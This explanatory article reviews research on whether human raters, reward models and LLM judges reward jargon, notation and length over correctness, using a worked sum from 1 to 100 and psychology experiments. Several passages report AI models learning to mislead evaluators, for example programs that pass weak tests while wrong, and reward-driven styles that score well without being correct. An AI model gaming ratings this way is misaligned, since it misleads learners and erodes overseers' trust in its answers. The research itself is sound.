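# Rewarding answers that look sophisticated in mathematics, code and science tutoring

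## What is an answer that looks sophisticated, and how can it earn reward?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word in very large collections of text. Developers then train them further on ratings. A person, or another model in a person's place, compares answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones picked. Researchers also use such ratings to rank finished models.

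Ratings help only when the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often hard in mathematics, programming and science. A rater who cannot check a proof or a program may judge it by how expert it looks. Technical vocabulary, formal notation, advanced methods and length can all make an answer look expert. These features are *apparent sophistication* when they make the answer neither more correct nor more useful.

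*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from health advice. A plain answer to a question about the benefits of exercise is that it helps people keep a healthy blood pressure and weight. In the version with jargon, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis". Most people asking would learn less from the second version, though it reads more like a medical paper.

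### When complexity is needed

Some questions do need a complicated answer. A quick way to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. A proof that works for any last number n needs an extra step, because when n is odd the middle number has no partner. A programmer who writes a function for the sum has to decide what it should do with zero, a negative number or a piece of text, so the extra lines for those cases serve a purpose. An expert who already knows the pairing trick may want a more complicated method because it also gives the sum of the squares.

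The same notation can therefore be padding in one answer and necessary in another, depending on the question and the reader. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of this kind to a model that compares answers. Under the rule, a difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement of the question. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the question asks for them. The rule works well for a sum or a program, but it does not mention clarity, which matters a great deal in tutoring because a learner may be able to follow only one of two correct explanations.

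### Four answers to one sum

Suppose a learner asks for the sum from 1 to 100 and could receive any of these answers:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on. That makes 50 pairs of 101, so the sum is 5,050. | Multiply 100 by 99 and halve the result. The sum is 4,950. |
| **Elaborate** | Let f(k) = k(k − 1)/2 and Δf(k) = f(k + 1) − f(k). Since Δf(k) = k, the sum telescopes to f(101) − f(1) = 5,050. | Let f(k) = k(k − 1)/2 and Δf(k) = f(k + 1) − f(k). Since Δf(k) = k, the sum telescopes to f(100) − f(1) = 4,950. |

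The elaborate answers rewrite each number as a difference between neighboring values of a function, so that adding the differences cancels everything except the two end values. The wrong version stops one step early and gets 4,950, which is the sum from 1 to 99. The plain wrong answer contains the same error, with 99 where 101 should be.

When a rater prefers the elaborate right answer to the plain right one, the learner still gets 5,050, but with an explanation that is harder to follow than necessary. That is a fault of style, and it may be no fault at all if the learner is studying difference operators. Preferring the elaborate wrong answer to the plain right one is a fault of substance, because the learner gets the wrong number.

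A rater can have one fault without the other. Someone who always checks the number first and uses polish only to break ties has the fault of style but will never choose 4,950. Evidence that raters like notation is therefore not enough to show that notation gets errors past them. A rater who picks the elaborate wrong answer may also have simply missed the error, and might have picked a plain wrong answer just as often. To attribute the mistake to the elaboration, an experimenter has to test both the elaborate and the plain version of the wrong answer.

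Many studies test only one of the faults. Bharadwaj and colleagues test style. They have a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite it again to remove that feature. The two rewrites form a counterfactual pair that should differ in little else. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests substance. It presents right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. It then checks whether reward models, which score answers numerically, score the right answer above the wrong one in each of the nine style combinations. Its "hard accuracy" covers the combinations in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. No combination compares a plain right answer with an elaborate right one. The styles differ in length and formatting, and the benchmark does not test jargon or formalism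 separately.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of answer to grade-school mathematics problems: concise right answers (171 words on average), wordy right answers (477 words) and wrong answers of ordinary length (184 words). Their standard is that extra words alone should not lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. An older model scored right answers above wrong ones more often when the right answers were wordy. Several newer models tended to give wordy answers lower scores, so a concise wrong answer could beat a wordy right one.

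### How choices become scores

Developers commonly use people's ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) covers in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for the system to imitate, then ranked several of the system's own answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then trained the system to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments.

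A rater's judgment loses much of its detail before it reaches the reward model. Some raters mark their preference on a scale with several steps, but Lambert explains that developers reduce this to which answer won. The winner only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. A rater who sees the two answers that give 4,950 will still choose one, and it will enter the data as the preferred answer.

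The usual way to fit a reward model to such choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. For each recorded choice, training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. This formula has no term for correctness, so if raters chose the elaborate 4,950 over the plain 5,050, the reward model fits their choices better by scoring 4,950 higher.

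Liu and colleagues give scores that can go into the formula, taken from an actual reward model. The question was about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The right answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. An otherwise identical answer that wrongly named quantum entanglement scored 4.47. A third answer, with the same error and an added closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

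The right answer scores 4.48 and the longer wrong one 4.66, a difference of −0.18. Since e^0.18 is about 1.197, the probability that the right answer wins is 1/(1 + 1.197), or about 45.5%, compared with 54.5% for the longer wrong answer. In this example the correct physics added 0.01 points and the closing phrase added 0.19. Liu and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often reward models behave this way.

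A small gap in scores can have a large effect, even when it corresponds to a chance of only 54.5%, which is close to even. Developers often generate several answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, in which case the longer wrong answer beats the short right one every time. Training can also amplify small gaps. In GRPO, a training method that Chen and colleagues describe, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. If half the answers score 4.48 and half score 4.66, the push toward the higher-scoring half is practically the same as it would be for a gap ten times as large. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how far this can go.

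### Judges and automatic checks

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often replace human raters with an LLM judge, a general language model given the question, the answers and grading instructions. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's choices between answers, and researchers use judges to compare finished models by counting how often each model's answer is chosen.

A judge's instructions can also favor answers that look sophisticated. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a chatbot test, includes "depth" and "level of detail" among the qualities to consider, as Lambert's reproduction of it shows. This gives a judge a reason to choose the difference operators over the fifty pairs, so whoever wrote the instructions is partly to blame for the fault in style.

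The distinction between judges and reward models has also become less clear, because some newer reward models write an explanation before they choose. But Chen and colleagues argue that if training rewards only the final choice, such a model learns that length or formatting predicts the winner, then produces plausible criteria to justify choosing on that basis. They propose rewarding the model only when its choice is correct, and then in proportion to how well the differences it lists match reference evidence from checked comparisons.

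When an answer has a definite result, a program can check it without judging its style. Answer matching compares the final result with a known solution. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. Developers use these checks to build training pairs, in which a correct answer is preferred to an incorrect one, or use the result directly as the reward. Liu and colleagues used unit tests and answer matching to decide which of their code and mathematics answers were correct.

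For the sum from 1 to 100, answer matching gives full marks to both answers that reach 5,050 and none to the others. This stops wrong answers from earning reward by looking sophisticated, but it doesn't penalize needless operators in correct ones. It also ignores the working, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning passes.

Unit tests check a program only on the inputs someone chose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people checking programs wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. To imitate them, the researchers rewarded a model for passing only the two simplest of about 34 tests for each problem, so a program could be wrong and still earn the reward. A proof checker verifies every logical step of a formal proof, but it accepts needlessly long proofs as well as short ones.

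### Where the preference could come from

A preference for apparent sophistication could enter at three points in this process, and each calls for a different repair.

The reward for sophisticated-looking answers could start with the rater. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. Where only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This is only slightly more than half, and it may not reflect a preference for jargon, because the answers differed in other ways and the one with jargon may often have been better.

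A bias toward jargon could also arise in the reward model. If jargon were the only thing that separated the answers in those comparisons, a perfect Bradley–Terry fit would give it a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. A larger bonus would exaggerate the raters' preference. How far a reward model goes wrong depends heavily on its data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports hard accuracy on RM-Bench of 49.3% for an earlier reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and 86.5% for a new one of the same size and family trained on 26 million curated comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a different model on the older data and got 42.4%. Data are not the only factor, though, since the smallest model in the new series reached only 54.8%. Some reward models favor brevity, at least on easy questions. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), one gave its highest score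 for the capital of Italy to the single word "Rome", ahead of a correct answer that added the city's nickname.

The third possibility is that the sophisticated style arises in the model being trained on the reward. Wen and colleagues distinguish what developers want (a correct answer), what people approve of under time limits, and the automatic score that approximates those people's approval. During training, the model generates many answers that are scored, and it may develop a way of writing that scores well without being more correct, even if no rater ever saw an example of it. A chatbot that explains the sum from 1 to 100 with difference operators might have picked up the habit this way, or from textbooks it was trained on before any rating took place. To find out, a researcher would have to show the same pairs of answers to people and to the reward model, and compare the chatbot's explanations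 before and after training on the reward.

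## Do people rate explanations higher when they contain technical language or mathematics?

To test whether people reward technical language, psychologists write two versions of an explanation, one with extra technical terms or an equation, and compare the ratings. These experiments don't require a language model. Most participants are students or members of the public who signed up online, so the results apply best to raters with no training in the subject.

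### Jargon in weak and complete explanations

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, the largest set on this question. The first three used phenomena that few people can explain: why crystals called wine diamonds form, why scented candles might cause bladder cancer, and why some candy gives off light when crushed.

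One explanation for the candy was circular, since it only restated what it should explain: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Cruz and Lombrozo added jargon to it in two ways. One version kept the plain wording and added mentions of colliding "charged leptons" (the family of particles that includes electrons) and "electromagnetic waves". The other replaced plain words with technical ones and stayed about as short as the original: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released".

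They did the same with two better kinds of explanation. In the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges energy, and the energy is absorbed and given off again as visible light. Minimal explanations gave only part of the mechanism.

Each kind of explanation had its own experiment, with about 730 participants. Everyone read three explanations of different phenomena, one plain, one with added jargon and one with substituted jargon, and rated them from 1 to 7. The table gives the average satisfaction with the plain version and how much jargon changed both ratings.

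| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain version | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon substituted | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. In minimal and complete explanations, adding jargon had no detectable effect on satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it. Jargon made explanations harder to understand in every case but one, where the difference (−0.10) could be chance. When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found the explanation less comprehensible but more satisfying.

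Even with the boost from jargon, a circular explanation scored about 3.5, well below the 4.4 of a complete explanation without jargon. Different people rated the two, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that jargon does not usually make a circular explanation score higher than a complete one. A chatbot answer that sets out every step is more like the complete explanations, so raters like these would not score it higher for using jargon and might score it lower.

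### How jargon covers a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice when a plain circular explanation is missing something. When the explanation contains a technical term, people assume that the term stands for the missing part, even if they don't know what it means.

To test this, they asked 1,014 people to rate how satisfying an explanation was and how far it had "gaps", or missing information that a complete explanation would need. Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points, but not with the complete ones. It also made the circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this effect was weaker for the complete ones.

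A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the researchers multiply the effect of jargon on perceived gaps by the relation between perceived gaps and satisfaction. In one of the later experiments, jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each extra point of perceived gaps went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. The product, (−0.44) × (−0.65), is about 0.29, which accounted for the whole effect of jargon on satisfaction in that experiment. In the experiment with 1,014 people, perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the effect (0.48 points, with the other 0.37 not passing through them).

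This kind of analysis has a known weakness. The researchers controlled the jargon but not how many gaps people saw, so someone who simply liked an explanation might have rated it well on both questions. Two further experiments in the series provide stronger support. Having to answer a question about the phenomenon or explain it themselves made people less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon.

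Cruz and Lombrozo repeated the test with invented words because the real jargon may have been informative. A participant who remembers some physics learns something from "charged leptons collide" that is not in the plain sentence. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, they scrambled "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The 509 participants still found circular explanations more satisfying with the invented words than without them.

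The invented words raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points, roughly half as much as real jargon had with the same five phenomena. The two groups of participants were different, but given the gap between the results, the objection could be partly right, and some of the benefit of real jargon may come from words that people half recognize. The invented words had no meaning, so content cannot explain the rest of the benefit.

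In a further experiment with 1,012 people, the researchers put the explanations into mock social media posts and used more natural-sounding invented terms, such as "bensatonicity". Jargon again raised satisfaction, by about 0.3 points. The researchers had removed the question about jargon, so the effect does not depend on a questionnaire that draws attention to it. The evidence is still narrow, since all of these experiments used the same five phenomena, which Cruz and Lombrozo chose partly because participants would not know them.

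### An equation that means nothing

Mathematical notation may have a similar effect. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues admired mathematics they could not follow. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to judge research from its abstract. The two abstracts, both from well-cited papers, were about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and how a criminal record affects job seekers.

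Every participant read both abstracts. One abstract, picked at random, ended with an extra sentence that introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation's symbols didn't correspond to anything in either abstract.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average than the one without. The advantage varied with the participant's degree:

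| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The overall effect is modest. The difference between a person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the average advantage is less than a quarter of that. The figure for mathematics, science and technology has a margin of error of four to five points either way, so a small preference for the equation is possible there too. The result for medicine comes from only 16 people, so it is very weak evidence.

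Eriksson used only one equation and two abstracts. He also did not test whether mathematical training protected people from the effect, and those with science degrees may have differed from the others in some other way. Experience of reading research did not seem to reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

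This result may be consistent with the finding that jargon helped only circular explanations, even though the abstracts were not circular. An abstract leaves out most of the methods and analysis, and a reader who cannot see them may take an equation as a sign that they are rigorous. The equation would then make up for missing information, as jargon did in the circular explanations, although Eriksson did not ask participants whether they thought anything was missing.

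### Irrelevant brain science

Most of the research on this question has added irrelevant statements about the brain to explanations of psychological findings. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and four co-workers published the first such experiments in 2008, and *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes them in detail. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Either could include a statement that brain scans had traced the curse to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

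The brain statement did not explain the curse of knowledge, so it should not have affected the ratings. It raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students on a neuroscience course. The 48 neuroscience experts did not rate bad explanations higher when the statement was included, and they rated good explanations lower. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones overall.

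The statement about the brain also made each explanation longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effects of length and neuroscience by writing long and short explanations with and without neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to +3, long explanations scored 0.22 points higher than short ones, and explanations with neuroscience scored 0.23 points higher than those without. Each effect held independently of the other. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, a difference about three times as large as either effect.

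In another of their experiments, about 260 people chose the more satisfying of two explanations or said that both were equal. This is close to how developers collect preference data. One explanation was always good and the other always circular, and the researchers varied which of them mentioned the brain:

| Explanations that mention the brain | Trials in which people chose the good explanation |
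|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

People saw the circular explanation both with and without neuroscience, which is the control needed to test whether they respond to substance. They chose the good explanation about 12 percentage points less often when neuroscience was added only to the circular one. In the other 48.3% of trials, they either chose the circular explanation or answered "equal". Most of the drop came from undergraduates. Among the paid online workers, the difference between the first and last rows of the table was too small to rule out chance.

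Participants also had to give reasons for their choices. When at least one explanation mentioned the brain, participants mentioned it in 58% of their reasons, and in 84% of those they counted it in the explanation's favor. One participant wrote that the explanation seemed "more factual" because it talked about parts of the brain.

In a third experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that mentioned only "brain scans" with ones that mentioned "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Participants rated both higher than explanations with no neuroscience, but the technical terms did not raise ratings further. Naming something that could pass for a cause seems to have been enough for these explanations. Studies of irrelevant neuroscience are therefore only indirect evidence about the effect of jargon.

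#### How large and how reliable the effect is

Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments from 28 publications. On average, people rated material with irrelevant neuroscience 0.25 standard deviations higher than material without it. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of material with neuroscience would be higher than one of material without it about 57% of the time. Small studies that found no effect seemed scarce in the literature, so the true average may be lower. Answers with jargon had a similarly small advantage in the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined.

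With eight outlying experiments excluded, the effect was also larger when each participant saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each saw only one kind (0.18). This matters for AI training because raters usually compare answers. But comparison also helps raters see when one explanation gives a reason and the other does not.

The question people answered made an even larger difference. Among experiments that showed each participant one kind of material, the effect was 0.28 for ratings of satisfaction, quality or felt understanding, but only 0.09 for whether people agreed with the material or found it convincing. Mentioning the brain seems to make people like an explanation more, but not believe it much more. A rater who picks the "better" of two answers is probably judging something closer to how much they like each answer than how much they believe it.

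Väth and colleagues also collected new data from 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience lowered the rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, but barely changed the rating of the bad one (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). However, the exercise used a single item, and results varied a lot from year to year.

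Their online study used all 18 phenomena from the 2008 experiments and had 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise rose. The 2008 experiments had found that bad explanations benefited more than good ones, but this study did not. One possible reason is that Väth and colleagues had moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence. Weisberg and colleagues had found little effect for the one item that already had this structure, and suggested that the separation makes irrelevant material easier to spot.

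Attempts to extend the effect beyond psychology have had less success. Some researchers proposed that people like any explanation that refers to a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that mentions chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, tested this "reductive allure" in three preregistered online experiments, some with the original materials, and could not reproduce it. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than previously thought or changing over time.

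An earlier failed replication is less informative. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a student project that also found no significant effect. However, the project found no significant difference between good and bad explanations either, although that difference was very strong in the original study, so it may easily have missed a smaller effect.

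The null results of Wilson and colleagues are a reason for caution about general claims that jargon raises ratings. They do not directly contradict Cruz and Lombrozo, who found an effect only in circular explanations and replicated it in each of their later samples. But that effect rests on five phenomena, so it needs testing with other material before anyone applies it to every kind of technical answer.

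### When people prefer the plain version

Other research has found that jargon puts people off. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 participants in which jargon made scientific text harder to process, even when the text defined its terms. The jargon also made people feel less connected to the scientific community, which in turn affected their reported interest and how much they felt they had understood. A chatbot that uses a technical term and then explains it may therefore still put some readers off.

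People can also prefer a simple solution to a complicated one that is just as good. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) asked 73 people to fit items of different sizes into bins so that the total size packed was as large as possible. Such a problem can have several best solutions. The participants first solved some problems themselves, then saw pairs of equally good solutions and said which was easier to understand.

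Pegler and colleagues measured complexity in three ways and estimated the effect of each while holding the others constant. The first was how far a solution departed from an obvious method, which is to put the largest items that fit into the largest bin, then move on to the next bin. A typical difference between two solutions on this measure (one standard deviation) cut the odds of choosing the more complex one by 27%. The odds fell by 21% for the second measure, how complicated the contents of each bin were, and by 31% for the third, how far the display was from being sorted by size.

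This resembles the choice between the plain and the elaborate right answer to the sum from 1 to 100, except that participants said which solution was easier to understand and were not asked which was better. Someone can find the solution with fifty pairs easier to follow and still give the one with difference operators a higher mark. The third measure also concerns layout, so part of the result reflects tidy presentation rather than simple solutions.

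*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that attach an empty label to the thing they explain, so a general preference for simplicity cannot explain all of the results.

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers ask people to rate. When Cruz and Lombrozo replaced plain words with jargon in circular explanations, the same people rated the explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would have collected data favoring jargon, while asking only about comprehensibility would have favored plain words. Raters who are told only to pick the better answer must each decide which of these qualities to judge.

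### Is jargon a fair sign of expertise?

These raters may be behaving sensibly. People who know a subject use its terms, so someone who cannot check an explanation may reasonably treat the terms as a sign that its source is competent. Cruz and Lombrozo take this view seriously, noting that a technical term can act as a placeholder for knowledge that other people have. In several of their experiments, jargon made participants more inclined to consult an expert, which is a good outcome for someone who cannot judge the science alone.

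They found that jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations (somewhat more for circular ones), but made only the circular ones more satisfying. If trust in the source fully explained the effect on satisfaction, complete explanations should have become more satisfying too. Trust could still explain part of it, because a reader who already has a full explanation can judge it by its content and has less need for clues about who wrote it.

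How well technical terms indicate a good explanation depends on who uses them. Suppose that experts write half of all explanations, and that they use technical terms in 60% of theirs while other people use them in 20%. Out of 100 explanations, 40 then contain technical terms, and 30 of those come from experts, so seeing the terms raises the probability that an expert wrote the explanation from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that a chatbot uses technical terms in 60% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The terms then don't help a rater tell whether an answer is right.

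The figures are invented, but the second case is a real possibility for language models, which can produce technical vocabulary whether or not their answers are right. Cruz and Lombrozo are also concerned that models may learn from people's preferences to use jargon by default. As models use more jargon by default, raters can learn less from its presence in an answer.

The defense also confuses judging expertise with judging an explanation. Someone deciding whether to trust a doctor has good reason to look for signs of training, but a rater has to report whether this particular answer explains the matter. If the rater thought "I don't follow this, but the writer probably knows", the recorded choice would not show it.

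### Which raters and answers are most at risk

Training in the subject is the best protection these experiments have found. The neuroscience experts in the 2008 study did not rate bad explanations higher when they mentioned the brain, and in the study by Väth and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings less as expertise increased. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not, on average, give higher ratings when Eriksson's equation was included.

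A little knowledge of a subject does not seem to protect raters from being swayed by irrelevant technical detail. The students on a neuroscience course in 2008 were drawn to irrelevant neuroscience more strongly than the novices were. It also swayed the undergraduates tested by Weisberg and colleagues more clearly than the online workers, perhaps because the undergraduates' courses had taught them to expect explanations that involve the brain. High expertise does not guarantee careful marking either. Some of the experienced academics in the study by Väth and colleagues gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. Developers may therefore get more protection from matching each rater to the subject of the question than from hiring raters with "a science background".

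The quality of the answer also matters. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon raised ratings only when the explanation had almost no content. Together, these results suggest that the risk is greatest when a rater with little expertise reads an answer with a gap in it. Nobody has clearly shown this combined effect in a single experiment. Väth and colleagues tested for a three-way interaction between expertise, explanation quality and neuroscience, and found no significant effect.

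In mathematics, technical language could hide a missing step. If a learner asks why the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, a model might answer that the result "follows from the telescoping property of the discrete antiderivative". A rater who knows difference operators will see that the answer names a method without applying it, but other raters may assume that the phrase contains the proof. This is more likely with hard questions, because fewer raters can follow the answer and the model is more likely to leave out steps it can't work out.

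## Do reward models score jargon and elaboration above plain answers?

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models and human raters the same pairs of answers to test whether the models favor jargon more than people do. The reward models scored the version with jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while a majority of the human raters preferred it in 20.9%. The models marked jargon down much less often than people did, though they did not favor it overall.

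### Pairs that differ mainly in jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their counterfactual pairs from 100 single-sentence English questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered each question and then rewrote its answer using "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon".

When GPT-4o adds jargon, it may also tidy a sentence or drop a detail, so a comparison between the jargon version and the original answer could also reflect those changes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the jargon version in simple language that a non-expert could follow, and compared the two rewrites. The other changes GPT-4o tends to make should affect both.

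The match is still imperfect. When the researchers had GPT-4o change an answer's length, they told it to change nothing else. For jargon, they left out that instruction and asked for text that would suit a technically proficient audience. A version written for experts may have fewer explanations as well as harder words, and people may have disliked it partly because of the missing explanations.

The researchers made similar pairs for length, list formatting, agreement with the user, and vagueness. They tested four reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 families, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

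### Skew and miscalibration

Two rates summarize the choices. For each pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model scores the jargon version higher and 0 if it does not. Let hᵢ be 1 if most of the human raters prefer the jargon version and 0 if they do not. With N pairs:

Skew rate = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N) / N

Miscalibration rate = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |m_N − h_N|) / N

The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks jargon. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model and the human majority pick different versions. Five invented pairs show how the two can diverge:

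| Pair | Score, plain | Score, jargon | Model picks jargon (m) | People pick jargon (h) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model's skew rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the rate for people is 2/5, or 40%. The miscalibration rate is 3/5, or 60%, which is three times the 20-point gap between the skew rates. In pairs 1 and 4 the model picks the jargon answer when the majority prefers the plain one, and in pair 5 it picks the plain answer when the majority prefers jargon. Neither rate accounts for the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.1 counts as much as a lead of 0.8.

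A perfect reward model would have a miscalibration rate of zero, but its skew rate should match the human rate, which doesn't have to be zero or 50%. If people prefer the technical version of some answers, the model should too.

### What people and models chose

For the jargon pairs, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Three people judged each pair. They could pick either answer or call it a tie, and they had to explain their choice. Excluding pairs with no clear winner left 91. The human figure of 20.9% is 19 of those 91 pairs.

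The reward models' miscalibration rate for jargon was above 50%. A model that simply picked the plain version every time would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs. The different skew rates alone account for at least 26.6 points of disagreement (47.5 − 20.9). The rest comes from choosing jargon in the wrong pairs. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the expected disagreement would have been

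0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 ≈ 0.485,

or 48.5%. The actual rate was slightly higher, so the scores gave practically no clue to when people would want the technical version.

Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this failure. The agreement score gives a pair 1 point for a unanimous vote and two-thirds of a point for a two-to-one vote. The jargon pairs averaged 77.3%, which means about 29 votes were unanimous and 62 were split. Random voting would average 75%. But random votes would almost never favor the plain version in 72 of 91 pairs, so the raters' general dislike of jargon is real. Three other raters might still have reached a different verdict on a particular pair, and no model could match such verdicts perfectly.

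Jargon was not the feature that reward models chose most often. They scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. A high skew rate is not a fault in itself, because people may share the preference. Reward models scored answers with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, so miscalibration for lists was only about 13%.

The LLM judges' preferences also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. The judges chose the answer that agreed more with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

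### Why jargon won in the training data

All four reward models learned from the same comparisons, version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. When only one answer in a comparison contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This seems odd, because people in the experiment disliked jargon.

The two results are compatible if jargon tends to come with something that raters value. In an invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair contains jargon. In 60 pairs, the answer with jargon also gives more useful information, and it wins 45 times. In the other 40, jargon is the only difference, and the answer with jargon wins 9 times. That answer therefore wins 54 of the 100 comparisons, even though raters reject it more than three-quarters of the time when jargon is the only difference.

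A reward model that could measure useful information would learn from such data that jargon makes an answer less appealing. But useful information is much harder to detect than technical words. A model that relies on the words instead gets a small majority of the training comparisons right, but misjudges answers that contain jargon without useful information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that raters notice jargon more when it is isolated than when it occurs alongside other features, as it does in the training data. Different people also made the two sets of choices, about different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

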